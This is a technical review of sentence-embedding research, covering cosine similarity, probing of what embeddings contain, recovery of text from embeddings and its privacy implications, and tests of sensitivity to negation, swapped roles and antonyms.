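These derivations cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but tested none. Whether a sentence encoder has these problems depends on its loss. Contrastive losses and Sentence-BERT's regression objective compute the cosine during training, so a rescaling that changes the cosines generally changes the loss too. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) makes this argument for vectors that training keeps at length 1. Scaling vectors to length 1 only after training does not help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed their directions.

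Shared weights also protect siamese networks. The film example multiplies a coordinate on one side and divides it on the other, which a network can't do when it encodes both sentences with the same weights. The objection applies more directly to search systems that train separate query and document encoders on plain dot products and then compare documents with each other by cosine.

Bouhsine lists Sentence Transformers among the safe cases, but the original softmax objective is an exception. If one coordinate of u and v becomes ten times larger, so does that coordinate of |u − v|. Dividing the corresponding weights in the classifier's matrix W by 10 then leaves every predicted probability unchanged, while the cosine changes. So the loss used to train the 2019 models allows the arbitrary rescaling that Steck and colleagues describe. Training started from BERT's weights and changed them in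 small steps, which probably prevented extreme rescaling. The resulting cosines agreed with human ratings, so they were far from arbitrary.

Bouhsine shows that rescaling can't alter the cosine scores of encoders normalised in training, but these scores can still be poor measures of meaning. The argument doesn't establish the paper's claim that they "reflect genuine semantic relationships", because what they reflect still depends on the training pairs.

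### Other ways to compare vectors

Spearman correlation is an alternative to cosine that compares the rank order of the coordinates rather than their size. The vectors (50, 1, 2, 3) and (60, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.999 because their first coordinates are so large. Their ranks are (4, 1, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 2, 1), and the Spearman correlation is 0.2 because the first coordinate now counts only as the highest rank.

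Parupudi compared this rank-based measure and 17 others with cosine on 19 encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. In the nine encoders with more than 1 per cent of their variance in one coordinate, the rank-based measure raised the average correlation with human labels by 0.053 over cosine. In the other ten it made no difference, and the best alternative for each encoder and dataset gained only 0.001 on average. The share of variance in one coordinate predicted the gain well (a rank correlation of 0.86). Removing the ten directions of highest variance cut the alternatives' advantage in the first nine encoders by 87 per cent, while removing ten random directions cut it by only 10 per cent.

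The spread of a model's variance across its coordinates was a more reliable guide than its training type to whether alternatives to cosine would help. E5-Mistral is contrastively trained, but one coordinate holds 2.6 per cent of its variance, and the alternatives helped. A high baseline alone does no harm. Random pairs in E5-large have an average cosine of 0.70, but its variance is well spread, and cosine ranks pairs as well as any of the alternatives.

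Cosine is therefore adequate for ranking short English texts with the usual fine-tuned encoders, at least compared with other simple formulas. A better formula can't make up for an unsuitable encoder. Cosine reached an average correlation of 0.32 in the crowded group and 0.60 in the other, so the gain of 0.053 closes less than a fifth of the gap. Parupudi did not test long documents or comparisons across languages.

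*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes recos, a measure that also uses the order of the coordinates but keeps their values. When the dot product is positive, recos divides it by the largest dot product that any reordering of the coordinates could produce. The vectors (1, 5.5, 2, 4) and (1, 8.5, 2, 4) have a cosine of 0.98 but a recos of 1, because their coordinates have the same order from smallest to largest.

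Across 11 models and seven STS datasets, recos did better than cosine in 71 of 77 comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.29 points, from 65.83 to 66.12. The largest gain was 0.96 points, for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. BGE, E5 and GTE, which are built for comparing texts, gained about 0.1 points. By comparison, fine-tuning on NLI raised the scores of averaged BERT vectors by 20 points on the same datasets.

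Measures based on the order of the coordinates also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged but can reorder the coordinates, which can change both recos and the rank correlation. Ai acknowledges that it is unclear what a shared order means when the axes don't correspond to recognisable features. Computing recos also requires sorting the coordinates, and this extra computation becomes significant in searches over billions of vectors.

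## What can be recovered from the vector

To find out what an embedding contains, researchers usually train a model, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from the embedding alone. For example, to test for tense, they embed thousands of sentences, label each with the tense of its main verb, and train a classifier to predict the label from the vector, keeping the encoder's weights fixed. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors must contain information that correlates with tense.

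The simplest probe is linear, meaning it scores each label by a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. A probe with one or more hidden layers can also detect patterns that no weighted sum captures.

### What a probe can show

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the vectors contain. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had, using word vectors from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. For a control task, they assigned every word a random tag from the same set, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained probes of the same design to predict these tags. A probe can learn the control task only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control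 task.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on real parts of speech. But the largest learned the random tags almost as well, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

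Control tasks are still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A word seen in training recurs in the test data, but a sentence rarely does, so memorising a random label for each sentence would not help with new ones. Studies of sentence embeddings therefore use other baselines, such as averaged word vectors or an encoder with random weights.

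A successful probe also doesn't show that anything besides the probe uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations.

A property that a linear probe can recover from an embedding may have little effect on the similarity score. Suppose that embeddings have length 1 and that one coordinate is 0.05 for past tense and −0.05 for present tense. A linear probe could recover the tense from this coordinate without error. But two sentences whose embeddings differ only in this coordinate have a cosine similarity of 0.995, because cosine gives the coordinate no extra weight.

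### Ten properties of a sentence

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known probes for sentence embeddings. They are ten tasks on sentences of 5 to 28 words from books, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. The encoders tested are older than Sentence-BERT. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of them, both LSTMs of the type used in InferSent, which take ready-made word vectors as input. One has random weights and the other was trained on NLI.

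| What the probe predicts | Always choosing the commonest answer | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | NLI-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence, in six bands | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Which of 1,000 chosen words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 87.3 |
| Depth of its grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 41.6 |
| Sequence of its main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.5 |
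| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 65.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| Whether the object is singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 80.3 |
| Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 62.1 |
| Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

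Averaged word vectors do surprisingly well at predicting the tense of the main verb, although an average can't show which verb is the main one. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because the main verb has the sentence's most common tense in 95 per cent of the test sentences. A probe for the main verb's tense may therefore be detecting the general tense of the sentence. The averages do little better than guessing on tasks that depend on word order.

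Training on NLI lowered accuracy on all ten probing tasks compared with random weights, yet it produced the embeddings that worked best in applications of all the training tasks studied. Encoders trained to translate did better on most of the probes (90.3 per cent on whether the subject is singular or plural, for example) but worse in applications. So one embedding can be more useful than another even if a probe recovers less grammar from it.

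Conneau and colleagues also compared probe accuracy with results on practical tasks across more than 40 embeddings. Higher accuracy on word content correlated with better results on every task, while higher accuracy on length correlated with worse results on most. They conclude that these tasks don't require particularly abstract knowledge, and that knowing the words of a sentence helps a lot.

A failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing. An encoder trained to reproduce its own input must store the words, but the word-content probe was right only 17.5 per cent of the time. The words were probably present in a form the probe couldn't decode.

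In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) ran eight of the ten tasks on newer encoders. One was a version of SimCSE made by training RoBERTa contrastively on NLI data, so the results allow an approximate comparison of RoBERTa before and after that training.

| What the probe predicts | RoBERTa, average of tokens | SimCSE from RoBERTa | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
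| Length | 82.1 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| Tree depth | 42.9 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 75.0 | 56.7 | 63.0 |
| Order of joined clauses | 73.2 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Number of the subject | 86.5 | 81.6 | 78.6 |
| Number of the object | 84.2 | 78.7 | 76.7 |
| Tense | 87.6 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Word content | 62.6 | 60.8 | 66.2 |

SimCSE has much lower accuracy than RoBERTa on length and sentence structure, but nearly the same accuracy on tense and word content. This may be because contrastive training weakens information that doesn't help to match texts, since two sentences with the same meaning can differ in length and structure. Part of the drop may also come from SimCSE's normal use of the classification token's vector instead of an average. The results for all-mpnet-base-v2 are similar, but it starts from MPNet, so the comparison with RoBERTa is less direct.

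### From token vectors to the average

In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) examined the token vectors that three sentence encoders produce before pooling, using 20,000 sentences of American English. In all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a linear probe identified a token's part of speech with 0.89 accuracy, and a nonlinear probe did so with 0.94. The researchers conclude that most of the syntactic information is linearly encoded.

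The nonlinear probe makes only a little more than half as many errors, so the gap is not trivial, but Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that some of it could come from the probe memorising words. The baselines here, shuffled inputs and random guesses, don't test for memorisation.

Tehenan and colleagues then tried to split each token vector into parts with a recognisable meaning. Their method, sparse dictionary learning, writes the vector x of token t as a weighted sum of K fixed vectors called atoms:

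x_t ≈ z_{t,1} d₁ + z_{t,2} d₂ + … + z_{t,K} d_K

Each d is an atom, and each z is the strength of that atom in the token. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero. For MiniLM, the best version had 64 atoms, with about five active in any one token. Training finds the atoms and strengths that minimise

Σ_t ‖x_t − Dz_t‖² + λ × (error in predicting the token's grammatical labels from z_t)

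where D is the whole dictionary and λ sets the importance of the labels. (The full version has an additional term for the token's context-free vector.) One resulting atom responds mainly to surnames such as "Wheeler" and "Fuller", and another to numbers such as "400" and "1500". The labels are part of the training, so the atoms match grammatical categories partly by design. The match doesn't show that the encoder itself works with these units.

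The decomposition carries over to the sentence embedding because averaging the token vectors is the same as averaging the strengths. If z̄_k is the average strength of atom k and s is the sentence embedding, the atom's contribution is

a_k = z̄_k (d_k · s)

Suppose that in a ten-token sentence, a number atom has strength 2 in one token and a noun atom has strength 1 in four tokens. Their average strengths are 0.2 and 0.4. If the two atoms have length 1, are at right angles and make up the whole embedding, they contribute 0.04 and 0.16 to its squared length, or 20 and 80 per cent. Averaging therefore gives the number a small share of the embedding, even though it may be the most important detail in the sentence.

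In MiniLM, nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the sentence embeddings, and punctuation contributed far less. Among grammatical roles, the subject, the object and the root of the sentence (often the main verb) contributed most. Numbers had little influence. Frequency probably explains part of the ranking, since nouns are common and numbers are not, but it can't explain why punctuation contributed so little.

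The analysis of averaging covers only one model and one dictionary, and it leaves out whatever the 64 atoms fail to reconstruct. It also measures contributions to a single vector, so a component that contributes equally to every sentence would rank high even though it would not help cosine similarity tell sentences apart.

### Counting and checking propositions

A proposition is a minimal unit of meaning. "The factory, built in 1920, closed after two years" contains at least two: the factory was built in 1920, and it closed after two years. Li and colleagues, whose study found a similar signal in MiniLM and Qwen3-Embedding, used probes to predict how many propositions a sentence contains and whether a given proposition belongs to it. They used 6,093 sentences from English Wikipedia that three annotators had each divided into propositions, including 5,062 to train the probes and 539 to test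 them.

Length is a serious confound for the first question, because longer sentences usually contain more propositions. Token count alone has a correlation of 0.749 with the number of propositions, and 0.810 on the test sentences. The test figure is higher than those for the two Qwen probes (0.768 and 0.789) but lower than that for the MiniLM probe (0.827).

Li and colleagues therefore removed the variation explained by sentence length from both the predictions and the human counts, then correlated what was left. The probes kept a correlation of 0.40 to 0.49, while the correlation for token count fell to about zero. The second check used 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same length but different numbers of propositions. The probes chose correctly 67 to 71 per cent of the time, while two rule-based counters, one modelled on a tool from psycholinguistics, did so 42 and 48 per cent of the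 time, no better than guessing.

The embeddings contain some information about the number of propositions beyond what length explains. The annotators' counts had a correlation of 0.735 with one another, and Li and colleagues describe the probes as matching this human ceiling. But the token count exceeds it too, so reaching it is little evidence that a probe counts well.

The probes also undercounted propositions in long sentences, by an average of 1.5 to 2.3 in the longest tenth (48 to 98 tokens). Some of this error may come from the probes rather than the embeddings, since a regression with imperfect information tends to pull extreme values towards the average.

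An earlier pilot by the same researchers shows how easily a probe can mislead. It used 48 sentences, far fewer than the number of vector coordinates, and computed a whitening transformation from the same sentences used for evaluation. The results suggested that a modern encoder was much better than MiniLM (0.58 against 0.14 after controlling for length) and that whitening was essential. The larger study contradicted both findings. The pilot's probe had in effect memorised the answers, and cross-validation had not detected this.

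For the second question, Li and colleagues used an NLI classifier, which takes the sentence and the proposition together as input, as a cross-encoder does. They tested it on 2,411 propositions that belonged to their sentence and 2,156 that did not. Half of the latter came from the same article as the sentence. The classifier's accuracy was 92.8 per cent. It accepted 98.1 per cent of the propositions that belonged, but also 16.0 per cent of the wrong ones from the same article and 10.5 per cent of those from unrelated articles.

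Some of these false positives are true in context. A sentence about how "he" began his acting career doesn't state that Timothée Chalamet is an actor, but a reader of the article would infer it. The classifier accepted 43 per cent of the non-members with this "X is a Y" form, but the form made up only about 5 per cent of all non-members, so it accounts for roughly 45 of the 285 false positives. These figures don't support the abstract's statement that the errors are mostly of this kind.

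Cosine similarity did not separate members from non-members, since both averaged 0.68 to 0.71 with the sentence. Even after whitening, the scores correlated at only about 0.30 with the NLI classifier's verdicts.

Li and colleagues also report that a sentence's embedding is almost entirely outside the space spanned by the embeddings of its propositions, with a residual of 0.94 for MiniLM and 0.9999 for Qwen3. This is hard to reconcile with the cosines, because if a sentence has a cosine of 0.7 with even one of its propositions, the residual can be at most √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.71. The residuals may come from whitened vectors, in which case they could have the same problem as the pilot.

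The evidence against cosine is therefore weaker than the evidence for the NLI classifier. It comes mainly from the 48 pilot sentences, and none of the tests used a classifier trained on the two embeddings. Cosine clearly failed on these sentences, but the vectors may still contain the information needed to check a proposition.

### Reconstructing the text

A more demanding test is to recover the text itself. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, which guesses the text from its embedding, embeds the guess with the same encoder, and repeatedly revises the wording to bring the two vectors closer. With GTR-base, a search encoder that produces 768 numbers, it reproduced 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it reproduced 60.9 per cent of passages of about 32 tokens but 8.0 per cent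 of those of about 81 tokens.

The inexact reconstructions were often close. The longer passages and their reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.99, although 92 per cent of the reconstructions contained at least one error. The vectors contain enough information to recover a text word for word in many cases, but the exact wording of these longer passages affects the cosine by only about 0.01. Some of the recovered wording may come from the generating model's knowledge of English, which makes some word orders far more likely than others.

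Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results. They recovered 94.0 per cent of texts exactly for GTR-base at 32 tokens and 8.1 per cent for the OpenAI encoder at about 81 tokens. They also found that recovery depends on the text lengths used in training. A reconstruction model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8 per cent of the 32-token passages. The same model recovered 36 per cent of easy passwords and 4 per cent of hard ones, so even text without ordinary meaning can be recovered.

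In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested newer commercial encoders on 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, or roughly a dozen words. The table gives the percentage of texts that the method recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

| Text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
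| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The health-related texts are questions and requests to a chatbot, not patient records. Many follow set patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may make them easier to complete once the topic is known. The rates also depend on the effort spent. GTR-base scored far lower here than in 2023, but Elaasar and Lopes used different texts, at most five rounds of revision and a simpler search. The lower scores are therefore not evidence that embeddings have become safer, and the three encoders might rank differently under another method.

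Exact wording seems to be lost faster than topic as texts get longer. *Rep2Text* (2025) reconstructs text from the vector of a single token inside a language model, which is a different task from inverting a sentence encoder. Its score for shared words fell from 0.46 with inputs of 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 and 256 tokens, and its score for longer matching phrases kept falling. Its score for topic was still 0.68 at 256 tokens.

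An embedding can reveal personal information even when the exact text can't be recovered from it. Morris and colleagues also tested 32-token extracts from clinical notes, with invented names in place of the real ones. They recovered only 26 per cent of the extracts exactly, but 89 per cent of the full names. They conclude that embeddings need the same precautions as the text itself. Elaasar and Lopes likewise recommend access controls and retention rules that suit the original text. An organisation that deletes its documents but keeps their embeddings may still hold some of the personal information the documents contained.

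Storing the vectors less precisely offers partial protection. When Seputis and colleagues rounded each coordinate to 8 bits, search quality stayed almost the same on five datasets. The overlap in word sequences between originals and reconstructions, scored from 0 to 100, fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of arguments, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on short questions from Quora. Adding a small amount of random noise also reduced recovery in both their tests and the original ones. But *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack on noisy vectors that trains a model to remove the noise without seeing the clean embeddings.

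## Which differences in meaning move the score

A probe can detect details in an embedding that hardly affect the cosine score, so researchers test the score directly with minimal pairs. These are pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect, such as the verb, a "not" or the order of two names.

### Nouns count most

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, generated sentences from templates so that they could vary each part independently. The simplest template yields sentences such as "The cat quickly vanishes." With two articles, eight nouns, two adverbs, four verbs and two punctuation marks, it gives 256 sentences and 32,640 pairs. They embedded the sentences with all-mpnet-base-v2 and fitted a linear regression that predicts each pair's cosine from the parts the two sentences share:

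z = constant + 2.26 × same subject + 0.74 × same verb + 0.33 × same adverb + 0.24 × same punctuation + 0.07 × same article

Here z is the cosine in standard deviations above or below the average pair, and each "same" is 1 if the sentences share that part and 0 if they don't. "The cat quickly vanishes" shares only its subject with "The cat slowly moves", but shares its verb and adverb with "The planet quickly vanishes". The shared subject adds 2.26 to z, while the shared verb and adverb together add 1.07. The two sentences about the cat therefore get the higher cosine, although the cat does different things in them. The five yes-or-no variables explain 67 per cent of the variance in the cosines.

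A second template adds an object to test the effect of who does what to whom. Sharing both nouns in the same roles adds 2.98, and sharing them with the roles swapped adds 2.85. A shared verb adds 0.73 and a shared adverb 0.49. The table applies these coefficients to the sentence "The cat quickly chases the dog", with a pair that shares no noun, verb or adverb as the baseline.

| Compared with | What has changed | Predicted gain in cosine (standard deviations) |
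|---|---|---|
| The dog quickly chases the cat. | roles swapped | 4.07 |
| The cat slowly chases the dog. | adverb | 3.71 |
| The cat quickly draws the dog. | verb | 3.47 |
| The cat quickly chases the robot. | object | 2.66 |
| The robot quickly chases the tree. | both nouns | 1.22 |

Swapping the roles lowers the score by only 0.13 standard deviations, about a quarter of the drop from replacing "quickly" with "slowly". The score depends mostly on which things a sentence mentions and very little on who did what to whom.

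Two longer templates gave the same result. In sentences where a man does three things to three animals, shared nouns and shared verbs both raised the cosine. Whether each verb went with the same noun in both sentences had less than a tenth as much effect. In sentences such as "The cat secretly sells the dog to the rat", each shared noun added 0.90, and keeping the nouns in the same positions added 0.03.

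The finding that nouns count most is less certain than the finding that roles make little difference, because it depends on the choice of words. The nouns in the first two templates, which include "cat", "planet" and "wind", differ widely in meaning, while the only adverbs are "quickly" and "slowly". The nouns' advantage shrank in a template with long descriptions of the subject, where all the nouns were animals. There, sharing both nouns added 2.14 and sharing the verb added 0.89. In the sentences about selling, a shared adverb added slightly more (1.05) than an additional shared noun. Nikolaev and Padó repeated their experiments with other words and got similar coefficients, but they did not match the nouns and verbs for how much they differ in meaning. This problem doesn't affect role swaps, because both sentences use the same words.

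Unmodified BERT, with averaged token vectors, gives more weight to punctuation and background details than the fine-tuned models do. In the simplest template, shared punctuation added 0.84, more than a shared verb (0.58). When a long description such as "that my brother saw yesterday" followed the subject, sharing the description added 1.62 and sharing both nouns only 1.00. In all-mpnet-base-v2, the description added 1.01 and the nouns 2.14. Fine-tuning had moved weight to the main participants, which is useful for finding texts on the same subject. Nikolaev and Padó suggest, but did not test, that this reflects the training data, since questions and online conversations tend to stay with the same people and things while the actions change.

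The study covers only two fine-tuned encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-distilroberta-v1, which share most of their training data. The sentences are short and artificial. None of the replacement words were chosen as synonyms, so the results can't separate sensitivity to particular words from sensitivity to their meanings.

### Swapped roles and scrambled words

More natural sentences show the same weakness. Jina AI, which develops embedding models, reports a cosine of 0.988 between "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" with its encoder jina-embeddings-v3. A travel site that searched by cosine alone would rank the two flights almost equally. For "Coffee tastes better than tea" and the same sentence with the drinks swapped, an older Jina model gave 0.946 and bge-base, an encoder from another developer, gave 0.972. These examples are hand-picked, but they fit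 the regression results.

Jina AI also shuffled the words of 180 sentences at random. With bge-base, the average cosine between a sentence and its shuffled version was 0.93 for sentences of three tokens and 0.88 for sentences of 30. This encoder uses the classification token's vector, so averaging that ignores word order can't fully explain the high scores. Versions with 33 million and 335 million parameters gave similar results.

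A cosine of 0.9 is hard to interpret without a comparison. *ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each altered sentence with a paraphrase of the same original. In one example, which begins "Fewer than a dozen FBI agents were dispatched", the paraphrase rewords the whole sentence, while the altered version only swaps "dozen" and "analyze". An encoder passes if the original is closer to the paraphrase than to the altered version by some margin.

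On pairs of duplicate questions from Quora, all five of the older encoders tested, including Sentence-BERT, usually put the original question closer to its scrambled version than to its duplicate. Several general language models did better, especially LLaMA-2, although they were not trained to produce embeddings. This agrees with the probing results in which contrastive training weakened information about sentence structure.

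It is less clear that the scrambled sentence about the agents should be far from the original. A reader can easily guess what it was meant to say, and might well judge it closer to the original than a loose paraphrase. The flight sentences are better evidence of a fault, because both make sense and they describe different journeys.

### Shared and missing information

Sentences can also differ because one contains more information. *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings* (Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) treats a sentence's content as a set, so that two sentences have an overlap, a difference and a union. If sentence A is "Emma enjoyed her walk in the park and took many photographs" and sentence B is "Emma walked in the park and admired the blooming flowers", their overlap is "Emma walked in the park". The difference is what A has and B lacks, such as the photographs,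 and the union is everything in either sentence.

One study had GPT-3.5 fuse neighbouring sentences from news stories, which gave about 192,000 examples, and tested 16 encoders on them. In one test, the content shared by sentences A and B must be at least as close to each of them as they are to each other. Averaged over several required margins, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 passed in 29.0 per cent of cases and all-mpnet-base-v2 in 28.7 per cent, while embeddings from language models passed in 24 to 25 per cent. In a similar test of the difference between A and B, the first two models scored 34.8 and 33.0 per cent and the language models 14 to 20 per cent.

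The margins probably account for some of this gap. Language models not trained for similarity produce vectors that lie close together, so the differences between cosines are often smaller than a fixed margin, even when they have the right sign.

Other tests in the study are easier to pass than they look. One subtracts B's vector from A's and checks whether the result is closer to the difference sentence than to B. For vectors of length 1,

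(A − B) · B = A · B − 1

which is never above zero. The result of the subtraction therefore always points away from B or is at a right angle to it, and the difference sentence can pass without resembling it much. The two all-* models passed about 75 per cent of the time.

Another test projects a sentence's vector onto the plane that contains the vectors of A and B. The overlap landed between A and B in almost every case, which Bansal and colleagues count as a success. But any sentence equally similar to A and B will land there, whatever its content, as long as the similarity is positive. The union usually landed between them too, so in this test the vectors did not distinguish what two sentences share from their combined content.

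### Negation

Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of small edits in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and made six altered versions of each. One version adds a negation, so "And that is why it is (or was) illegal" becomes "And that is not why it is (or was) illegal". In others, they replaced "illegal" with a near-synonym, an antonym ("legal"), a random word that BERT suggested for the gap ("here") or a misspelling.

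They tested 60 encoders and adjusted the cosines for each encoder's average on random pairs. Several of the encoders start from the same pretrained network, MPNet, and differ in their training pairs:

| Training pairs for MPNet | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Random word | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Paraphrases, including NLI | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
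| All available pairs (two versions) | 0.92 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.83–0.85 |

The score for a negated sentence ranges from 0.71 to 0.95 depending on the training set, while the score for a synonym hardly changes. Insensitivity to negation therefore depends on the training data and is not a fixed property of the network or of single-vector encoding. The hard negatives in NLI data push a sentence and its negation apart. Question–answer pairs provide no training signal to separate them, since a negated answer still answers the question. The all-* models, which are trained on a small share of NLI data, treat negation much more like models trained on question–answer pairs than like those trained on NLI. In the all-* models, a misspelling lowers the score more than a negation does.

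STS scores don't show this difference. Two of the encoders averaged 81.07 and 81.12 on the usual STS tests, but their scores for negated sentences were 0.88 and 0.73. Chiang and colleagues point out that STS pairs typically share far fewer words, so they rarely test the effect of changing a single word.

Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, tested more kinds of negation in a search setting. As well as "not" and "no", their classification includes prefixes and suffixes ("impossible"), verbs with a negative meaning ("refuse", "lack"), pairs of opposites and words that make exceptions ("besides"). Each test item has two queries, which differ only in the negation, and one matching document for each. The model must rank the right document first for both queries, which random guessing achieves 25 per cent of the time.

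A model that ignores the negation does worse than guessing. If q₁ and q₂ are the query vectors and d₁ and d₂ the matching documents, all of length 1, success requires

q₁ · (d₁ − d₂) > 0 and q₂ · (d₁ − d₂) < 0

When q₁ and q₂ are almost the same, the two products nearly always have the same sign. The model then ranks the same document first for both queries, so it gets one right and one wrong and fails the item. This explains how all-mpnet-base-v2 could score only 8.1 per cent when Truong and colleagues evaluated it on NevIR, an earlier test of the same design.

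In tests by Petcu and colleagues, all the encoders that turn each text into a single vector, except Sentence-T5, did poorly on every type of negation. Sentence-T5 was trained partly on NLI data, and versions of it were also among the most sensitive to negation in the Reddit test. All but one of the cross-encoders did well, as did both versions of ColBERT, which encodes queries and documents separately but keeps one vector per token. Across the models, results for negation with words such as "besides" differed significantly from those for every other type, and Petcu and colleagues describe this kind as much harder to encode.

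GPT-4o-mini wrote the test items, and human annotators got only about 66 per cent of them right, so some items are probably ambiguous or faulty. A high score therefore means less, but this can't explain why the single-vector encoders did so much worse than the cross-encoders on the same items.

### Antonyms

An antonym can reverse a statement without any negation word. In the Reddit test, the all-* versions of MPNet gave a score of 0.83 to 0.85 when a word was replaced with its antonym, such as "illegal" with "legal", compared with 0.92 for a synonym and 0.82 to 0.83 for a random word. The antonym therefore lowered the score more than a synonym did, but only about as much as a random word, which suggests that these encoders treat an opposite much like any other wrong word.

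To pass the test by Mahajan and colleagues, a model must give a lower cosine when "Fewer than a dozen" is changed to "More than a dozen" than when the whole sentence is reworded. The older encoders mostly failed. On the Quora questions, the sentence with the antonym was usually closer to the original than the paraphrase was, by up to 0.3. Most language models also failed, though LLaMA-2 again did somewhat better than the others.

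The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Chiang and colleagues change one word at a time and find that an antonym lowers the score more than a synonym does. Mahajan and colleagues compare a single antonym swap with a paraphrase that changes many words, and the many small reductions from the paraphrase add up to more than the one large reduction from the antonym. The second comparison is closer to search, where a relevant text rarely uses the same words as the query.

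### Why a newer test finds negation easiest

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the results on negation. Its test starts with an English sentence and its translation, then changes only the English. For example, "The doctor believes the treatment works" becomes "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The encoder succeeds if the translation is closer to the original English than to the edited version, called a foil. Guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time.

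They apply four kinds of edit to three collections of translated texts, which cover more than 275 languages. One kind replaces a word with a hypernym, a more general term, as when "penguin" becomes "bird". The table averages their results over 17 encoders.

| Collection | Negation | Swapped roles | Antonym | Hypernym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| WMT24++ | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
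| BOUQuET | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On average, negation is the easiest edit to detect in all three collections. The paper describes it as consistently the easiest, but individual encoders vary more. Negation was easiest for 15 of the 17 encoders on FLORES-200 and on BOUQuET, but for only nine on WMT24++. LaBSE, one of the best encoders in the test, did slightly better on hypernyms than on negation in all three collections.

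ALEE differs from the earlier tests mainly in its metric, which checks only which of two cosines is higher. Suppose a translation has a cosine of 0.90 with the original English sentence and 0.89 with the negated version. The encoder passes, even if the two English sentences have a cosine of 0.97 with each other, which would count as insensitivity in the Reddit test. An encoder can therefore detect negation more reliably than other edits and still give negated sentences very high scores. Michail and colleagues acknowledge that their metric doesn't assess absolute similarity.

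ALEE also removes the advantage that shared words give to the wrong sentence. Its editing method comes from *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), which used it for an English-only test. The method converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph by a rule and generates a new sentence from it. In that paper's example, "The snake bites the tiger" is paired with a paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", and a foil, "The tiger bites the snake". The foil shares far more words with the first sentence than the paraphrase does. In ALEE, the reference sentence is in another language, so it usually shares few words with either English version. An encoder that would score the foil above the paraphrase in English can therefore pass when the reference is a translation.

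The graph method may also make ALEE too easy. A person wrote the original English sentence, but the foil has gone through a parser and a text generator, which can lose details or garble the wording. In one role swap, "The effect the team was looking for" turned into "The effects that the tide looks at". An encoder could give that foil a low similarity score without encoding who did what. Comparing the foil with an unedited version of the original that went through the same steps would separate the effect of the edit from the effect of this damage.

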